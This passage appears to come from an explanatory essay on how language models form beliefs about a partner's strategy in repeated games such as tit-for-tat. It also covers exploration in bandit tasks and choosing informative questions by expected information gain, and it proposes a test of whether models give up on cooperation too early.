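| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% |

Reasoning helped against four of the opponents but hurt against tit-for-tat, where the best policy is to cooperate. In the tit-for-tat games, the average probability that the model assigned to its opponent being tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects.

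Tirapongprasert and colleagues call this premature commitment. Sentences expressing confusion became rarer as the games went on, and the model's confidence rose whether or not its belief was right. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning for that round. In one example, it was nearly certain for about 17 sentences that the other player was using tit-for-tat. It then went back over one of its own earlier defections and, within a few sentences, argued itself out of the correct answer.

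The 94.6% figure is limited evidence of retraction. The researchers asked the model for an identification after every sentence, and its answers varied widely. Picking one of five options at random 13 times would include the right one at least once about 94.5% of the time. The model's successive answers are not independent guesses, and the example shows that it sometimes held the right belief for a while. But we don't know how long or how firmly it did so in the other rounds, so we can't tell how many rounds involved a true retraction.

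The timing within a round doesn't fit a simple account of early certainty either. In the median case, the model settled on its final identification of the opponent after 29% of its reasoning when the opponent always defected, and after 88% when the opponent played tit-for-tat. The model took longest to settle on tit-for-tat, the opponent for which its reasoning did the most damage.

The prompt contained past moves but not past reasoning, so the model also had to identify its opponent afresh each round. A wrong belief could last only if the model misread the record again or changed the record by defecting. The trap in the favour game is the second case. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is the same for tit-for-tat, a player that always defects, and a grim-trigger player that the model has provoked. Even a Bayesian that started with equal probabilities for these three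 would still give each of them one third.

The short memory makes this trap harder to escape. With the full history, the model could see that tit-for-tat had cooperated in the opening rounds. Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that a low probability for the true type is not always an inference error, because the ten visible rounds may fit several types.

A model in this position could still test its opponent. Suppose it believes the stated 70% chance of another round. It could cooperate once, defect in the next round while it watches for a cooperative reply, and go back to cooperating if it sees one. Compared with constant defection, this loses 1 point if the opponent never responds and gains about 3.6 points on average if the opponent plays tit-for-tat. The test is worthwhile if the model thinks there is more than a 22% chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A model that puts that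 chance at one third and keeps defecting has settled on defection too soon, given its own beliefs.

The experiment's averages don't show how often this happened, because the probability assigned to tit-for-tat was near one in some games and near zero in others. In the games where it was near zero, not testing would be the right choice given the belief, but the belief was far too confident. Telling the two failures apart would require comparing each game's probabilities with its moves.

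Against grim trigger, the model chose the best move 88% of the time after reasoning, but this high score comes largely from rounds after it had already ended the cooperation. The model's own defection turns the opponent hostile, and defecting is the best move from then on. That first defection may not have been a mistake for a selfish player. If an opponent has always cooperated and is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, permanent defection gains 6.7 points against the unconditional cooperator and loses 2.7 against either of the others, for an average gain of 0.4 points.

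### Whether models seek out evidence

Bandit problems test exploration more directly, because the player learns about a lever only by pulling it. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 simple bandit problems, with the rules and the history in the prompt. The models explored satisfactorily in only one arrangement, in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step and received a summary of each lever's results instead of the raw history.

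The models needed a summary, which suggests that they struggled partly because they had trouble keeping track of evidence. An agent that can't tell how little it knows about a lever has no reason to try it again, so poor updating can cause poor exploration. Better updating may fix some of this but not all of it, because an agent can know exactly how uncertain it is and still choose whatever looks best today, as the myopic agent in the favour game does.

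Even good exploration in bandits may not carry over to partners, because a test can change a partner but not a lever.

An assistant can often avoid this risk by asking a question. One way to choose the question is by expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer will reduce the assistant's uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(\theta)-\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,H(\theta\mid a,q)$$

Here θ is the person's preferences, q is a question, a is an answer, and H is the entropy of the assistant's beliefs in bits. The assistant gains no information from a question whose answer it can already predict, and 1 bit from a question that will settle which of two equally likely preferences a person has.

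The same measure applies to actions. In the favour game with a 10% slip rate, an offer yields 0.53 bits of information when the agent sees a 50% chance that its partner is a reciprocator, and 0.21 bits when it sees a 10% chance. Defecting always yields 0 bits and some uncertainty always remains, so an agent that chose its moves by information gain alone would never stop making offers.

The main weakness of information gain is that it counts every bit equally, whether or not it would change a decision. Suppose a travel assistant thinks a customer is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, and 90% likely to refuse a flight with a stop. Asking about seats gains 1 bit and asking about stops gains 0.47, so the assistant asks about seats. If every flight has both kinds of seat available, the answer won't affect which flight it should book, while the answer about stops might. An assistant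 that used the value of information would ask about stops instead, but this value is harder to calculate because the assistant has to work out what it would do after every possible answer.

Language models don't seem to choose informative questions reliably on their own. In *Active Preference Inference Using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that models often asked uninformative questions about people's preferences. The researchers had a language model supply the probabilities of different answers, then used a separate calculation to pick the question that would reduce uncertainty most. This method produced better results with fewer questions in a simplified shopping task.

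Training can also make a model more sensitive to how informative evidence is. A choice between two flights that differ only in price reveals a traveller's attitude to price more clearly than a choice between flights that differ in everything. The untrained Gemma model in the flight task did not respond to this difference, but the version trained on Bayesian guesses responded strongly. Qiu and colleagues didn't let the model choose which flights to offer, so they did not test whether it would use this sensitivity to offer more informative choices.

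### From the tested models to the strongest ones

Most of these results come from models that were small or old by the time the studies appeared, and newer models have since overtaken even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The flat learning curves in the flight task are probably the weakest guide to current systems, because none of those models had been trained to reason at length before answering. Sobotka and colleagues found that models with a scratchpad held more accurate beliefs and lost coherence more slowly. But those models still lost coherence, even though the games were of modest length and the likelihoods were written out in the prompt.

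Larger models and more reasoning effort don't guarantee better results. In hide-and-seek against the most sophisticated of the main opponents, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost 4.9 points per 50-round match as the seeker, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13. Xie and colleagues found no consistent gain from asking reasoning models for more effort. The tit-for-tat results show that thinking can even lead a small reasoning model away from cooperation. A stronger model might read the record more carefully, but it would face the same ambiguity after ten mutual defections.

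That ambiguity is the best reason to expect some form of the problem in stronger models. Better inference can correct under-updating and prevent unjustified certainty, but it can't extract information from replies that are equally likely under every hypothesis. A stronger model can notice that it has no more useful evidence and judge whether a test is worth making. No study described here measured that ability in a leading model playing a live game with a partner who might be willing to cooperate.

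Researchers could use the favour game to measure this. They would script a partner that ignores the first offer and returns later ones, tell the model the slip rate and the payoffs, and ask it before each move how likely the partner is to be a reciprocator. By the earlier calculation, a Bayesian with even initial odds should give up after one refusal if it expects ten days of exchange, but after three if it expects a hundred. A model that gave up equally fast in both cases, while stating correct probabilities, would be exploring too little. If it gave up because its stated probability had fallen much further than one refusal justifies, it would be becoming certain too early. If it kept making offers but its probability hardly changed when the partner began to return them, it would be under-updating.
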